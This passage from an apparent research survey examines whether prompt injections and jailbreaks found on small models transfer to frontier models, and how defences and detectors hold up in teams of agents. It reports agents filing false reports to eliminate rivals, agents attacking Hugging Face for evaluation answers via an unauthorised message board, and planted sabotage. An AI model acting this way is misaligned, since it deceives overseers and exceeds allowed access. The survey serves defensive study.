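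In the social media and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports, which removed honest competitors, although their training had included nothing about reporting. In the fishing simulation their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing agents that overfished also served their own interests. Agents that had only been prompted to win at all costs showed the reverse pattern, making somewhat more false reports than honest agents in the first two simulations and far more than the badly trained agents in the fishing one. Prompted agents are therefore an unreliable substitute for agents whose training went wrong.

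Open weights also let researchers train an attacker and a defender against each other. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes such a procedure, in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model attacks Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The related *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compares three versions of the training, using more than 16,000 attacks from the early rounds of each. New attacks resembling an earlier success worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than those resembling an earlier failure. The advantage was the same when the defender stayed fixed, so it did not depend on the defender's training. Researchers can make that comparison only if they control the training of both models.

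These are good reasons to use open models, but weaker reasons to use small ones. Ye and Steinhardt trained a model with 80 billion parameters, well above the usual limit for a small model, and also tested one with 120 billion. Neither line of work involves a team with a shared task. The agents in the simulations are rivals, and the attacker and defender in the training studies are each a single model. A trained saboteur inside a team building something difficult would be a more direct test, and a large open model would allow it.

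### Routine work

It is unclear how many deployed agents run on cheap models. If many do, a benchmark that used only frontier models on the hardest problems would miss much of what people use. A cheap agent that sorts invoices can still leak bank details. Hagag and colleagues also argue that ORBIT's team structure makes it realistic. Its orchestrators and specialists resemble commercial products such as Salesforce's Agentforce, and developers run several coding agents in one repository.

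The argument for cheap models and ordinary tasks is sound for teams of agents that do routine work. The best way to test a team that processes invoices is to give it invoices and run it on the model the company uses. But the results apply only to similar teams, not to mixed teams led by a frontier model or to work too complex for one agent to check another's contribution. Sabotage is also easily masked on routine tasks.

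Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a task is difficult. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that a group of their agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had coordinated through a message board they had set up without permission. Anderson, who also worked on ORBIT, writes that the agents seem to have looked for one another mainly after getting stuck. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weaker refusals, so the incident does not show how often this would happen in normal use. But agents that could have solved the evaluation easily would have had much less reason to look for help.

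## Do attacks found on small models work on frontier models?

The case for cheap models depends on their results carrying over, at least roughly, to stronger ones. Researchers call this transfer, but the word covers three different claims:

1. The same text works. An attacker copies a malicious message that fooled one model and sends it to another unchanged.
2. The same kind of attack works. The attacker keeps the method, such as faking a message from the user, but rewrites the text for the new target.
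3. The ranking stays the same. A model, team structure or defence that looks safer than another in one test also looks safer in the next.

Attack text that worked on a weaker model mostly fails when reused unchanged on the most resistant frontier models. The same kinds of attack often still work on these models, but only after someone adapts the text. Models' rankings by resistance vary considerably between tests, and a stronger model sometimes resists attacks less well than a weaker one.

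### Copying the text

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) is the most direct test of whether attack text copied from one model works on another. It used GCG, an algorithm that searches a model's internal parameters for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to obey an injected instruction. The string usually looks like gibberish to a person. The experimenters took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven other models.

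Strings built for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, the original target, 24.7% on Qwen3-32B, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strings seem to exploit something that models in the same family share. Model size does not explain the differences, since GPT-5-mini is a cheap model but was about as resistant as GPT-5, and Qwen3-32B was still vulnerable despite being eight times the size of the original target.

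Older frontier models were much easier to fool in this way. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) recounts that early GCG strings, made on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1. Those strings were jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) shows that such results can go out of date quickly. The best existing jailbreak method it tested succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 0% on GPT-5. A new method succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 19% on GPT-5.

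Recent papers disagree on how well jailbreaks transfer to frontier models. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts found on Qwen2.5-14B worked about half the time on some other open models, least often on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and at rates in between on Gemini. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks developed on a single open model worked at high rates on closed frontier models without changes. Those attacks set up a fictional conversation in ordinary language, so they may depend less on the quirks of one model than a string of gibberish does. However, most of the attacks found on smaller open models in that paper failed on the largest one.

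A public competition tested text written by people on a much larger scale. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with several AI laboratories and the British and American government institutes that test AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. In each of the 41 scenarios, the contestant controlled part of something the agent would read, such as an email or a code file, and had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user.

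After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

| Attacks that had worked on | Replayed on Claude Opus 4.5 | Replayed on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

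Attacks that work on resistant models usually work on vulnerable ones too, but the reverse is rare. The competition included no open model of 30 billion parameters or fewer, and the Qwen model in the table has 235 billion. But Qwen was the easiest model to fool in the replay, and none of the attacks that worked on it worked on Opus.

Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model where the attacks had previously succeeded. A fair comparison should therefore not assume that an attack always works on its original target. An attack that works 30% of the time on a new model may have lost less effectiveness than it seems.

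Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model. They chose these attacks because none of them transferred, presumably to avoid releasing text that works on commercial products, so the set can't be used to estimate how often attacks on Qwen transfer. The replay does provide an estimate, because it includes attacks on Qwen regardless of whether they worked on other models.

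### Adapting the attack

A real attacker can write new attacks instead of reusing old ones. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write prompt injections. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever the target obeyed an injection, so that it gradually wrote more of the kinds that worked.

This training breaks down when the target is too strong. The attacker makes K attempts at the same task, and it learns only if some succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of getting such a mixed group is

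1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

An attacker that makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one success if its success rate per attempt is 5%, but only a 1% chance if the rate is 0.1%. Against a frontier model, the success rate starts at practically zero, so the attacker has no successes to learn from.

Yin and colleagues solved this by training the attacker against a series of increasingly resistant models, ending with GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. They count these two as frontier models, although the first GPT-6 models were already available. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded within ten tries on AgentDyn, a set of 560 injection cases involving shopping, GitHub and everyday chores.

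| Models used in training, in order | Success on GPT-5.6-Luna | Success on GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final target | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | – | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Starting the attacker on a cheap model helped, but the choice of model mattered a great deal. Training on GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, barely helped against Luna, while training on the newer GPT-5-nano was enough for the attacker to start learning. Even then, it had to train against Luna before it could make progress against Terra.

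Once the attacker could beat Terra, it also succeeded against six models it had not trained against, including in 47.3% of cases on GPT-6-Luna and 35.5% on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2. Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised its success rate on that model to 82.3%.

Adapting an attack helps more against some models than others, though. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) started with a fixed injection from the AgentDojo benchmark. Their program, AutoPI, then rewrote failed injections using a model's feedback on why they had failed. In another mode, it worked through a catalogue of 132 ways to build an injection and tried to improve the ones that failed. The study also ran the attacker that Yin and colleagues had trained.

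| Attack | Scenarios broken on Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injection, one try | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed injection | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, working through the catalogue | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| Trained attacker from Yin and colleagues | 84.1% | 5.2% |

Rewriting the fixed injection raised the attack's success rate by almost 58 percentage points on Qwen but by only about two on Haiku, or two more of the 97 scenarios tested. A test with only the fixed injection would have found a modest gap between the models, but the rewritten injection succeeded more than ten times as often on Qwen as on Haiku.

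Damianakis and Psounis call Haiku 5.5 a frontier model, but it belongs to Anthropic's cheapest tier, so this is not a comparison between a small model and a frontier model. They did not attack Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have cost too much. AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write every attack, and a stronger attacker might have succeeded in more of Haiku's scenarios.

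Models seem to differ less in which kinds of attack work on them than in how often attacks succeed. The catalogue sorts injections into six classes, including disguising the source of the text, social pressure and presenting the situation as fiction. AutoPI found working injections from all six classes on Qwen and from five on Haiku, although it succeeded in only six scenarios on Haiku. In the competition, one group of nearly identical attacks told the agent it was inside a simulation. With small changes, these attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Planting fake reasoning for the agent to continue was among the three most successful strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open models alike.

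An attack with fixed text can also fail when only the task changes. On Qwen3.6-35B, the AgentDojo injection succeeded in about a tenth of the AgentDojo scenarios but in none of the 41 competition scenarios. Rewriting the injection made it succeed in 12 of those 41. When an old attack fails on a new benchmark, this doesn't necessarily mean that the system is safer, because the text may be a poor fit for the new task.

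### Whether the ranking holds

A developer choosing between two models may only need to know which is safer, not the exact attack success rates. The ranking would be easy to predict if more capable models were reliably safer. Within one family, the more capable models sometimes are safer. For example, contestants succeeded in 1.3% of attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5.

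The relationship between capability and attack success is weak across model families. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on the GPQA Diamond science questions and found a correlation of r = −0.31 (p = 0.3). Models with better scores tended to suffer fewer successful attacks, but this could easily be chance. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.7 and +0.3, so the result does not show that capability is irrelevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini, the highest rate in the competition, and 4.8% on Kimi.

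*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with longer tasks. It tested 19 models on 40 jobs in a computer terminal, such as fixing errors or deploying software. It hid malicious instructions in files, file names and program output, and ran more than 26,000 attacks without any defence. The correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro scores was −0.28. The plotted comparison leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which were among the most capable models in the study, so it gives little evidence about models at that level.

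Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in that study, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit cut its runs short. An agent that stops early has less time to do harm. Their separate check for physical traces of an attack, such as changed files, gave a higher rate of 11.4%.

Model size predicts security no better than test scores do. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) compared 31 models and found that larger versions of a model were not meaningfully more secure than smaller ones when neither reasoned before answering. Letting a model reason first usually made it more secure, except for the smallest models. The paper's benchmark, b3, uses 210 attacks chosen from more than 194,000 that people wrote in a game.

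Bazinska and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed much the same when they changed how they selected the attacks. This is encouraging, but people wrote all the attacks to fool seven models, and the 210 selected had the highest average scores across those seven. These 210 are therefore unusually good at transferring, the opposite of the 95 attacks released after the competition. The ranking may be stable across selections from this pool and still change when attackers adapt to a new model.

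The largest gap between models comes from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), which asked five models to write industrial documents, such as safety sheets and inspection reports, from material containing malicious instructions. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5 (one table in the paper lists the Claude model as 4.6 Sonnet). The other two small models, from Meta and Mistral, were almost as vulnerable as Qwen.

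A test on those small models would have greatly overstated the average risk for Claude. Instructions to ignore the original task never worked on Claude, but instructions to replace a true fact with a false one worked 45% of the time on Claude and every time on GPT-4o. Watson and colleagues suggest that the second kind of instruction looks like an ordinary correction. The models differ in age and maker as well as size, so the study cannot show that size caused the difference in results.

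A model's maker and training method probably matter more than its size or general ability. Hagag and colleagues also suggested this for harmful requests, and Dziemian and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

The harness, meaning the program around the model, can also affect whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in a simple harness and repeated them in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the rest would probably have failed on a rerun in the original harness too, since each had succeeded only once. But the share that worked again varied between models, from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, so a ranking of models from one harness may not hold in another.

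### When the stronger model does worse

Two studies found that more capable models were often easier to manipulate into causing harm. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) introduces BAD-ACTS, a benchmark of 238 harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files. It uses teams of agents built for five kinds of work, including travel planning, coding and financial journalism. One compromised agent had to persuade another to take a harmful action that the compromised agent could not perform itself. The attack succeeded 67.6% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 81.7% with a 70-billion-parameter one. The rates were 62.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 75.5% with GPT-4.1.

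These rates are high partly because Nöther and colleagues let each agent take a turn as the attacker and counted a success if any of them succeeded. The compromised agent also ran on the same model as its victims, so the larger Llama may have been better at manipulating other agents without being easier to fool. Two further tests help separate these explanations by using fixed attack text. A malicious instruction added to the user's request succeeded 52.0% of the time on the small Llama and 64.1% on the large one. When the instruction arrived through a tool, the rates were 27.5% and 30.9%. The larger model still did worse when the attack text was fixed, though only slightly in the tool test.

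Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, does not fit the pattern. Overall, the attack succeeded least often on Qwen3, at 40.1%, compared with 70.8% on the older Qwen2.5. But Qwen3's ranking depended on the task. The attack succeeded 94.6% of the time in travel planning, the highest rate of any model on that task, and 13.0% of the time in debates, the lowest.

In the other study, the user never makes a malicious request. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 computer tasks whose instructions sound harmless but lead to harm when followed. For example, the user asks the agent to handle an email whose attachment is a malicious script. The open models never refused, and larger ones generally did more harm because they were better at finishing the tasks. However, Claude Opus 4.5 did less harm than the cheaper Sonnet 4.5.

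The table compares a weaker and a stronger model from the same family in each study. The percentages are attack success rates, which studies define differently, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Weaker model | Stronger model | Which did worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3% | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% | Weaker |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B: 18.7% | Gemma 3 27B: 13.8% | Weaker |
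| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B: 20.9% | Qwen2.5-32B: 25.7% | Stronger |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5-Nano: 8.4% | GPT-5: 26.3% | Stronger |
| Nöther and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini: 62.4% | GPT-4.1: 75.5% | Stronger |
| Ding and colleagues | EvoCUA-8B: 94.0% | EvoCUA-32B: 97.7% | Stronger, by a little |
| Ding and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 73.0% | Claude Opus 4.5: 48.0% | Weaker |

Both patterns make sense once we split an attack into two steps. The model has to accept the harmful instruction, and then it has to carry it out:

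P(success) = P(accepts) × P(carries it out, given that it accepts).

If a small model accepts 90% of malicious instructions but can carry out only 30% of those, the attack succeeds 27% of the time. Against a more capable model that accepts 60% and carries out 80% of those, the attack would succeed 48% of the time. Against a frontier model that accepts only 5%, it would succeed just under 5% of the time, even if the model carried out nearly everything it accepted. The danger can therefore rise and then fall as models improve, and the point at which it starts to fall depends on how the laboratory trained the model to resist malicious instructions.

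The open models in OS-BLIND accepted every task, so they differed only in skill, and greater skill could only lead to more harm. GPT-5 behaved similarly in the terminal experiment. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the real work. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. The larger models in the sabotage experiment also did more damage, although they had been told to cause it.

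Models follow harmful instructions partly because they don't notice the danger. When shown fake pop-up windows, Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 94% of tasks and Opus 4.5 in 44%, because Opus often worked out that the window was not a real browser message. On projects with malicious setup scripts, the rates were much closer, at 76.9% and 69.2%. Ding and colleagues found that both models trusted the project's instructions and ran the scripts without reading them, so better reasoning did not help them notice the danger.

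A weak model can look safe just because it fails at the attacker's task, so experimenters need to report why attacks on it failed. Counting refusals is not enough, because explicit refusals made up at most 1% of attacked runs for every model in the terminal experiment.

### From one agent to a team

Most of this evidence comes from single agents. The competition, the GCG tests, AutoPI, the trained attacker and the terminal experiment all attacked one agent at a time. The b3 benchmark tests individual calls to a model, and the paperwork study tests document writing with no further actions. Only Nöther et al. and Ding et al. tested teams of agents.

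We can't infer an attack's success rate against a team from its rate against a single agent alone. Suppose an agent obeys a planted instruction 5% of the time. If four agents read it and any one of them can do the damage, the attack succeeds about 19% of the time. If all four must obey it in turn, the attack succeeds less than once in 100,000 attempts. Both figures assume that the agents fail independently, which is unlikely if they share a model.

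Working in a team can also weaken a model's own resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of OS-BLIND tasks when it worked alone, and in 92.7% when GPT-5 split up the tasks and Sonnet carried out the pieces. GPT-5 was probably not the cause, since a team with Sonnet in both roles did almost as badly. The team could take up to 25 steps and the single agent only 15, which may explain part of the rise.

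The way the team divided the work seems to explain much of the rest. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but had carried out as part of a team. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the original instruction again, and in 79.1% when given the team's list of smaller steps instead. Each step, such as typing a username, looks harmless without the purpose behind it. In another test with 80 tasks, the orchestrator refused 15 when it handed over each task whole, but five when it had to hand out the work in very small pieces.

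These two studies show that teams create dangers that single-agent tests miss, but they provide little evidence about teams of current frontier models. Nöther and colleagues used older models, and Ding and colleagues did not test Opus 4.5, the safest model in their study, in a team. Neither study tested an attack developed on a team of small models against a team of frontier models.

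## Do defences and detectors still work with stronger models and harder tasks?

In the sabotage experiment by McAllister and colleagues, larger models were better at both planting bugs and repairing them. All the agents in a team, including three honest planners, ran on the same model. This model was one of five sizes of Qwen 3.5 or Gemma 3, from 0.27 to 27 billion parameters.

In one version, a tester reviewed the code but nobody acted on the report. In the other, a fixer rewrote the code whenever the tester reported a fault. The table shows the attack drop on HumanEval in percentage points.

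| Model | No fixer | Tester and fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 53.7 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 2.4 |

With a fixer, none of the remaining drops in performance was statistically significant. Gemma may still have done slightly worse under attack, but this could be chance, since with a second set of prompts its 12B team did slightly better when attacked than when not.

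Huang and colleagues had earlier found that a faulty agent hurt a chain much more than a hierarchy. Based on these results, McAllister and colleagues suggest that the chain was weak because it lacked a correction step. This is plausible, especially since Huang and colleagues recovered most errors when they added an inspector or let agents challenge each other. But McAllister and colleagues didn't test a hierarchy. They also wrote their own malicious instructions, because the earlier method used GPT-3.5 to write them and some called for bad indentation, which stops Python code from running. Their experiment shows that a chain can recover from sabotage, but not that it is as resilient as a hierarchy.

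### How some bugs survived

Among the models with at least 9 billion parameters, 19 sabotaged programs still failed after correction on problems the honest team had solved. In seven cases the tester approved the faulty code. In one of these, Gemma 3 27B worked through an example by hand and reported the correct output, although the code returned something else. In 11 cases the tester reported a fault but the fixer's version still failed. For example, Qwen 3.5 9B's tester noticed that a loop divided by each prime only once, but the fixer added an unrelated speed-up and left the bug in place.

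The last case was the only failure of Qwen 3.5 27B, and the surrounding program caused it, not the model. The tester found the bug and explained how to fix it, but the program searched the tester's report for the phrase "NO_ISSUES", found it in a sentence about what the corrected code should achieve, and skipped the fixer.

The tester in this experiment could only read the code. Deployed coding agents can also run it, so a real correction stage might catch more than this one did. In other ways the test was easy for the defence. The attacker had instructions to mislead the tester with false comments, but it could not adapt to the tester's report or target the fixer. The three planners were honest, so the fixer had a sound design to work from. The problems were also short enough for a capable fixer to solve from scratch. McAllister and colleagues expect subtle bugs in a whole code repository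 to be harder to catch in a single pass.

### Defences outside the setting they were built for

An and colleagues tested defences on tasks that teams of agents often failed even without an attack. Their benchmark, ACIArena, has 1,356 cases, each pairing a harmless task with one of 28 attacks on a single agent. The attacker tampers with the agent's inputs, role description or messages to hijack the team for another purpose, disrupt its work or steal secrets.

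An and colleagues had a language model screen the tasks by rating their complexity and decomposability from 1 to 5. A complexity score of 4 meant at least four reasoning steps, or complex mathematics or code. A decomposability score of 4 meant the task split naturally into two or three parts with clear intermediate stages.

Six existing systems were tested on these tasks. In MetaGPT, agents take the roles of staff at a software company. CAMEL, AutoGen and AgentVerse divide the work in other ways, while LLM Debate and Self Consistency combine several answers to the same question. With GPT-4o-mini, every system except CAMEL solved between 40% and 74% of the tasks when not under attack.

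A low attack success rate can be misleading. A developer who compared systems only on that rate would have picked CAMEL, which performed worst on the tasks themselves. On medical questions, no attempt to hijack CAMEL succeeded, but the honest team answered only 7% of the questions correctly. An and colleagues suggest that the team may simply have failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. CAMEL was also the hardest system to hijack on coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 20% of the time and the team solved 14% of the problems.

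Teams running on GPT-4o were easier to disrupt than teams running on GPT-4o-mini, so the stronger model did not make them safer either. Teams running on the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B were also easier to attack than those on GPT-4o-mini, so vulnerability did not consistently rise with capability. The compromised agent probably ran on the same model as its teammates, so the GPT-4o teams may have faced a more persuasive attacker.

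G-Safeguard, one of the defences that An and colleagues tested, treats the team as a network, looks for agents that behave unusually and cuts their connections. The table shows its effect on coding tasks. Each cell gives the percentage without the defence, then with it.

| Team | Honest-team success | Hijacking success | Disruption success | Theft success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 58 → 40 | 93 → 67 | 96 → 96 | 54 → 34 |
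| AgentVerse | 60 → 47 | 50 → 33 | 60 → 75 | 62 → 56 |
| MetaGPT | 58 → 31 | 79 → 46 | 80 → 93 | 60 → 43 |

G-Safeguard reduced hijacking and theft, but MetaGPT lost almost half of its normal successes, and two of the three teams became easier to disrupt. An and colleagues blame the simplified setting G-Safeguard was designed for, where agents have identical roles and settle the answer by majority vote. If the defence wrongly removes one of five voters, the other four can still answer, but if it cuts off the only engineer in a software team, nobody writes the code.

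A defence against one threat can also make another worse. The sandwich defence repeats the user's task after any untrusted text to remind the agent of it. In MetaGPT, this cut the success rate of disruption attacks from 80% to zero but raised that of theft attacks from 60% to 72%. The theft attacks hide their instructions inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task may have reinforced those instructions.

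### Repeating the test on newer models

An and colleagues' own defence, ACI-Sentinel, did much better in their tests. After each step, a language model deletes everything from the agent's message that does not help with the user's request. This cut hijacking from 93% to 8% in AutoGen and from 79% to zero in MetaGPT. When An and colleagues optimised the attacks against the defence, their success rate in AutoGen rose from 7% to 37%.

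Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this benchmark on newer models in *MAS-Guard*, which shares its name with their defence. They ran 1,000 attacks on coding and mathematics tasks, using GPT-5.6-Terra, Grok-4.3 and Muse-Glimmer-30B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Defence | GPT-5.6-Terra | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
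| None | 24.0% | 40.0% | 58.1% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 22.5% | 29.6% | 39.5% |
| Sandwich | 14.9% | 21.5% | 50.3% |
| MAS-Guard | 11.0% | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| FIDES | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

ACI-Sentinel made almost no difference on GPT-5.6-Terra, and the 1.5-point drop could easily be due to chance. It still helped on the other two models, though much less than the best results from April suggested. The two studies used different mixes of tasks and attacks, so the newer models may not explain the whole change.

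One case suggests how ACI-Sentinel can fail. An attacker told an agent to put a real person's name in a copyright comment at the top of its code. The defence removed the surrounding text but kept the code, including the comment. A newer model may already ignore obviously irrelevant instructions, which would leave mostly attacks of this kind for the defence to catch.

FIDES was the most consistent defence on this benchmark. It keeps untrusted text away from the planning agent, which sees only a reference to the text and can query that text through a restricted channel. This protection relies less on a model recognising an attack, which may be why it worked about equally well on all three models. But FIDES did not reduce attack success on TAMAS, the benchmark by Kavathekar and colleagues, for GPT-5.6-Terra or Muse-Glimmer-30B. It also made agents less useful, with GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy on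 questions that required web search falling from 81% to 49%.

### Detectors that look for wrong answers

Some detectors rely on malicious agents giving bad answers. In *Among Us*, five honest copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained for a different field, worked with one malicious copy. Before the models combined their answers, a supervisor scored each model's output and disabled the models with the lowest scores. The supervisor was either another Qwen2.5-7B or an 8-billion-parameter reward model (a model trained to score answers).

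The experimenters made models malicious in four ways: prompting them, altering their internal activity while they ran, training them on bad answers, and rewarding them for poor responses. In systems that send each question to one chosen model, malicious prompts lowered performance by about 3% on average, while rewarding poor responses lowered it by about 12%. Tests that use only prompted saboteurs, such as the engineer in the HumanEval experiment, may therefore expose a defence to weaker attacks than it would face in practice.

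The mitigation methods restored about 95% of the original performance on average. They did worst on CocoNot, which tests whether models decline requests they should not fulfil. On CocoNot, they restored about 89% on average and 75% in the worst case.

However, a good score does not prove that the supervisor found the malicious model. In one setup where models gave each other feedback, the honest team solved 64% of the HumanEval problems. Adding a malicious model lowered this to 56%, and adding a supervisor then raised it to 88%. The final score was higher than the honest team's, probably because the supervisor also removed honest models that had answered badly. Running the supervisor on a fully honest team would separate the two effects, but the main results include no such test.

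Feng and Pan built their detector, SentinelNet, on a similar idea. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on more than 100,000 pairs of responses, labelling responses as good or bad mainly by whether the answer was correct. During a debate, each protected agent uses the detector to score the others and permanently ignores those with the lowest scores in each round. The tests had eight agents, three of them malicious.

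In the detailed comparison, the detector had an accuracy of 86% to 92% and a false positive rate of 8% to 13%, which falls short of the abstract's claim of almost perfect detection within two rounds. After three rounds, the teams answered 83% to 94% of questions correctly, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack. The detector also helped against three kinds of attack that were not in its training data, so it had learned more than the style of particular attackers.

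But these tests used questions that honest agents almost always answered correctly, so a wrong answer was strong evidence that an agent was malicious. On a hard task, honest agents often make mistakes too.

Suppose one of five agents is malicious and always wrong. A detector flags 90% of wrong contributions and never flags a correct one. If each honest agent is wrong with probability e, the detector's precision, meaning the share of its flags that fall on the malicious agent, is

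0.9 / (0.9 + 4 × 0.9 × e) = 1 / (1 + 4e).

If honest agents are wrong 2% of the time, the detector's precision is about 93%. If they are wrong 40% of the time, precision is about 38%, so most flags fall on honest agents. The chance of flagging at least one honest agent on a given task rises from 7% to 83%.

The detector's 90% success rate at finding errors cancels out of the formula, so even a detector that found every error would have a precision of 38% on the hard task. Precision stays low because errors are the wrong thing to measure. The actual detector would probably also miss more errors on the hard task, since a small model may be unable to tell which answer is right.

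Watching agents for longer can help. Suppose the detector labels an agent an attacker only after flagging it on five tasks in a row. If errors are independent from task to task, it catches the always-wrong agent 59% of the time and mislabels any particular honest agent only 0.6% of the time, even when honest agents err on 40% of tasks. Its precision is then about 96%. But a careful attacker could also be wrong on only 40% of tasks, choosing the ones that matter most, and this detector couldn't distinguish it from an honest agent.

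Removing the lowest scorers creates another problem on hard tasks. SentinelNet ranks the agents and drops the worst, even when none is malicious. This does little harm when nearly every agent has the right answer, but if only one of eight has solved the task, a weak detector might remove that one.

Feng and Pan also needed correct answers to label their training data, and they acknowledge that these may be expensive or unavailable in some fields. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a half-finished compiler has no answer key.

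### Checking whether an agent stays in its role

A detector can avoid some of these problems by checking whether an action fits the agent's job. In MAS-Guard, the developer writes a charter for each agent that describes its role and what it may send and receive. Fixed rules check who messages whom and in what format. A language model then checks whether the content fits the charter. Where possible, the system also monitors each agent separately for injected instructions and actions that the user did not request. Depending on the violation, it sends the agent feedback, asks the user for approval or blocks the action.

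Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks, four of them built for teams. They used Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, to do the checking.

| Agents' model | Attack success without MAS-Guard | With MAS-Guard | Harmless-task success without MAS-Guard | With MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
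| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

This is encouraging for defences that use little compute. The guard doesn't have to solve the agents' task, so it may not need to be as capable as they are.

The experiment also shows why a defence that works for single agents may not protect a team. On ACIArena, the checks on individual agents reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra only from 24.0% to 23.8%, while the content checks based on the charters reduced it to 12.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which tests single agents, the individual checks reduced it from 44.6% to 15.0%, and the charter checks only to 36.6%. A developer who tested only single agents would therefore have kept the individual checks, which did almost nothing against ACIArena's attacks.

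MAS-Guard would probably do worse in practice. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the charters after seeing each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases. For one benchmark on data leaks, the policy listed the forbidden fields and included information about attack patterns. A real developer would know less about the attacker. The attacks also came from existing benchmarks, so they were not designed to get past MAS-Guard.

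Blocking an attack can also leave the user's work undone. In one case, the user asked for a summary of research on quantum computing, and an attacker added an instruction to steal a researcher's identity. MAS-Guard blocked the whole message, so the theft failed but the user got no summary. Kachuee and colleagues measured harmless-task scores only in runs without an attack, so the scores don't reflect such losses.

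The bigger gap is sabotage that stays within an agent's role. A charter can forbid an engineer from adding web addresses or personal names to its code, but it can't easily forbid an inverted comparison, because writing comparisons is part of the engineer's job. Someone still has to check the code to catch that bug, and checking gets harder as tasks get harder.

### Reading the agents' internal activity

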